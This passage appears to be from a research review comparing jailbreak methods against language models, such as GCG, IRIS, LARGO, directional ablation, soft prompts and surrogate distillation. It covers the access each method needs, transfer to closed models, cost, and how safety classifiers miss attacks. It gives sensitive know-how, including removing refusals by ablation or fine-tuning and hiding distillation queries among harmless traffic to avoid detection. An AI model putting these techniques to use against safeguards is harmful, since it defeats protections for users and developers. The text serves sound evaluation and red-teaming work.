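A miss rate of 45% is realistic for at least one open classifier. *AnchorRep* tested several classifiers on 200 harmful and 200 harmless replies to choose a judge for its experiments. Llama Guard 3 caught 111 of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. The larger HarmBench classifier caught 160 but wrongly flagged 56, which would be far too many for a public service. Companies may have better classifiers, but they face the same trade-off.

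The failures may also be related, because an attacker can look for prompts that get past both barriers. Huang and colleagues' best prompt for o1-mini, for example, got past OpenAI's filter on nearly every request. Attackers can optimise text directly against a classifier too. Limiting repeated attempts helps against an attacker who has to try 50 prompts, but less against one who needs only a single prompt already tested on other models.

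These defences do not constrain someone who runs the weights on their own computer. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open model, and a company that hosts the model can use it, but a private user can leave it out. The only barrier left is then the model's trained refusal behaviour, which 100 steps of fine-tuning can remove. Developers deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore judge the risk by what the model can do with its refusals removed.

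## Access, cost and results of the methods compared

The methods differ most in the access they need, which decides whether an attacker can use them against a closed model at all.

### Levels of access

From most to least, the methods need:

1. Write access to the target's activations or weights, for directional ablation.
2. The ability to give the target arbitrary input vectors, for soft prompts.
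3. A source model's weights and thousands of harmless replies from the target, for surrogate distillation (training the source model on those replies before attacking it).
4. A source model's weights and the ability to send the target text, for GCG, IRIS and LARGO.
5. The ability to send the target text, for jailbreaks that people write by hand and for methods such as PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request.

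Each of the top two levels includes all the access to the target that the levels below it provide. An attacker who can change activations can also insert input vectors, and one who can insert input vectors can insert those of ordinary tokens. At the last three levels, the attacker gets only text from the target. These levels differ in how much text the attacker collects and whether the attacker also has a source model.

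The table assumes that the attacker develops the jailbreak on a different model wherever the method allows it.

| Method | Access to the source | Access to the target | Product | Evidence of transfer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | Text queries | String of tokens, usually gibberish | 87% on GPT-3.5 in 2023 with several suffixes; 2% on GPT-4o in 2025 with one | A long search for each suffix |
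| Directional ablation | None, because the attack runs on the target | Write access to activations or weights | Edited model | Produces no text to transfer; a direction mapped into another open model can work | Under $5 of compute for a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Soft prompts | Weights and gradients | Arbitrary input vectors of the same length | Vectors | Rare, except between nearly identical models | A gradient search on each source model |
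| IRIS | Weights, activations and gradients | Text queries | String of tokens or rewritten template | 22% or 76% on GPT-4o with one prompt, depending on the optimiser | 50 searches to find one good prompt |
| LARGO | Weights and gradients | Text queries | Fluent paragraph | 8–31% of the suffixes that worked on the source, on open models only | Up to 15 rounds of about 25 seconds for each request |
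| Surrogate distillation | Weights, which the attacker retrains | About 52,000 harmless replies, then text queries | Retrained source model, then text found on it | Better transfer in three pairs of open models | Collecting the replies and training on them |

The percentages come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

### What closed models expose in 2026

Every closed chat model returns text. Developers differ in whether they also offer token probabilities and fine-tuning.

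None of the six methods needs token probabilities from the target, but an attacker could use them. GCG's loss depends only on how likely the model is to begin its response with the desired opening. An attacker who could read that probability could compare suffixes on the target itself, without gradients or a source model.

Leading developers mostly withhold token probabilities. According to OpenAI's official reference page, *Create chat completion*, the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that reasoning models in the GPT-5 series return when someone requests the probabilities. But in another thread on the forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes getting them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. EvoLink, a commercial vendor, lists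 the request as rejected for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's interface for using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models always leaves the token-probability field empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide. Google's equivalent for Gemini didn't support token probabilities either when a developer asked in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a forum thread from the time of Gemini 2.0, though Google's own interface may differ.

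Fine-tuning gives a customer a limited kind of write access. The customer supplies examples and the company updates the weights, but the customer never sees the weights or activations, so they can't remove a chosen direction. They could still try to train away the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that, to prevent this, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many replies fail.

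OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. The service stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs. OpenAI lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning. Tessl, a software company, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's.

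These limits rule out directional ablation and soft prompts on the leading closed models. They also prevent an attacker from running GCG, IRIS or LARGO directly on such a model, though the attacker can still try text that those methods found on other models. Distillation remains possible because it uses only the target's replies. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes a harmless version, in which a developer trains a small OpenAI model on a larger one's answers. The small model would be a poor surrogate because OpenAI keeps its weights private too, so an attacker would need to train an open model instead.

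Some of the closed models in the published experiments will soon be unavailable. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which Hofer and colleagues tested, on 11 December 2026. It will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two of the main targets for IRIS, on 14 January 2027. Most researchers will then be unable to repeat those tests or try a new method on the same models.

### Comparing costs

Directional ablation is the cheapest of the six methods where an attacker can use it. Arditi and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 of compute for a model with 70 billion parameters. The method needs no gradients or examples of harmful answers.

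Search times for text attacks are harder to compare. Cakar and colleagues timed GCG and Soft-GCG on the same hardware, so the speeds of those two methods can be compared. But LARGO's average of under three minutes can't be compared with their 81 minutes for GCG, because each LARGO search produced a suffix for one request, while their searches produced suffixes meant for many requests.

LARGO's average also leaves out failed searches, which run for all 15 rounds. On Llama-2-7B, 42% of searches succeeded. If the successful ones took the reported average of 6.4 rounds, the average search, including failures, lasted nearly five minutes, and each working suffix took about 11 minutes of computing. About 13% of those suffixes then worked on Llama-2-13B, so each success on that model took roughly an hour and a half. Computing time per success on the target model would be more useful than time per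 successful search, but papers rarely report it.

Testing one prompt on 50 requests takes 50 queries to the target model, and testing 50 prompts on each request takes 2,500. On GPT-4o, the best IRIS prompt succeeded on 38 of 50 requests, or about 1.3 queries per success. Trying all 50 prompts raised this to 43 requests, at up to 58 queries per success. An attacker would need fewer queries because they would stop at the first success for each request.

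Distillation used about 52,000 replies from the target, more than 20 times as many as the 50-prompt test used. If a suffix works on 10% of attempts without distillation and 15% with it, about the relative gain Angell reported for larger models, each success takes an average of 6.7 queries instead of 10. The attacker would then need about 15,600 successes before distillation reduced the total number of queries.

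But the 52,000 distillation queries are all harmless, so a company that looks for harmful requests has little reason to notice them. The 2,500 queries in the 50-prompt test are all attempted jailbreaks and could get the account closed. Distillation therefore makes most sense for an attacker who can afford many harmless queries but expects to get away with only a few harmful ones.

### Which comparisons with suffix optimisation are fair

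A test of whether activations help text jailbreaks transfer should change only the search objective and keep the optimiser, source model, target model, judge and number of tries the same.

The closest published test is Huang and colleagues' comparison of GCG and AutoDAN with and without the IRIS objective. The gain from adding the objective was consistent across the GPT models, but its size is uncertain. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for AutoDAN's 20-point gain on GPT-4o is about 2 to 38 points.

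Even when both methods are scored by the same judge, it can be less accurate on one than the other. Huang and colleagues found that automatic judges missed harmful replies two to three times as often with IRIS as with the ordinary attacks, partly because IRIS sometimes led models to answer in code or a foreign language. This would make IRIS look weaker than it is. They also corrected some of the judge's mistakes by hand, which is fair only if reviewers check every method's replies equally and don't know which method produced them.

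Angell and colleagues' before-and-after test of distillation is also well designed in most respects. But they used the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each distillation run, while the original student had only one version. If they chose the checkpoint by how well its jailbreaks transferred, some of the gain comes from that choice rather than from distillation.

The experiments with Activation-Guided GCG and with the "push" term that Ball and colleagues added to GCG compare objectives fairly, but only on the source model.

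The comparison between LARGO and GCG uses the same source models, targets and judge, but the two methods use different optimisers. The size of LARGO's lead depends on which requests are counted. Across Li and colleagues' nine pairs of models, 15.0% of LARGO's successful suffixes transferred, about four times GCG's 3.8%. Counting all 200 requests for each pair, LARGO succeeded on the target 155 times out of 1,800 (8.6%), about six times as often as GCG, which succeeded 26 times (1.4%).

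LARGO does best on both measures. The first is better for judging how much of a suffix's effect survives transfer, and the second for judging how many requests an attacker can get answered.

Suffix length is another problem for this comparison. Li and colleagues gave both methods 200 tokens, ten times the length Huang and colleagues used for GCG. LARGO's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 13% with 50 tokens to 42% with 200 and 65% with 300. The paper gives no GCG results at the other lengths, so LARGO's lead might not hold for short suffixes.

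Comparisons between GCG and directional ablation depend on the system prompt. On Llama-2-13B with Meta's default system prompt, ablation succeeded on 6.9% of requests, one GCG suffix shared across requests on 8.7%, and a separate GCG suffix for each request on 28.0%. Without the system prompt, ablation succeeded on 61.0%. Arditi and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is more realistic for ablation. But an attacker running GCG on those weights can leave it out too, and the paper reports no GCG results without it. The shared suffix is a better comparison for ablation than the separate ones, because ablation uses one direction for every request.

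The comparisons are least fair when researchers take GCG figures from other papers, as Gupta and colleagues did for soft prompts and Huang and colleagues did for IRIS against circuit breakers.

### What an evaluator should require

Before accepting that a method transfers better than suffix optimisation, an evaluator should ask for:

- A baseline that differs only in the feature that supposedly helps. It should have the same source model, starting text, suffix length and computing budget. For a method that starts from a human-written template, the researchers should also test the template unchanged.
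- Results from the same version of the target, with the same system prompt and any outside filters recorded. They should include the success rate with no attack.
- Separate requests for choosing the best prompt and for testing it. Huang and colleagues report a 20% success rate on GPT-3.5 for the best plain GCG suffix from Llama 3 on new requests. An appendix gives 50% for the same source and target, apparently because the researchers both chose and tested the suffix on the same requests and the same target.
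- The number of tries per request and the total number of queries to the target, including any used to choose the prompt.
- Success rates on the source and the target, calculated over all requests. Rates for the suffixes that worked on the source are a useful addition but can't replace them.
- A judge that sees the original request and checks whether the reply would actually help. People should check a sample of replies from every method, without knowing which method produced them.
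- Repeated searches and enough requests. With success rates near 50%, it takes about 400 requests per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or fewer if the analysis compares the methods request by request. Replies can vary too. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, the setting that is supposed to prevent this.
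- Several targets from different developers, including at least one that resists ordinary suffixes. A gain on Vicuna says little about Llama 2, and a gain on a retrained copy of the source model says little about either.

A company testing its own model has less reason to give every attack the same number of tries. Huang and colleagues recommend testing a model with every available suffix, including those developed for other requests or on other models. On HarmBench, trying 50 IRIS prompts instead of one raised the success rate from 26% to 58% on GPT-4 and from 25% to 65% on the version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Either model's developer would have underestimated the risk by more than half by testing only one prompt.
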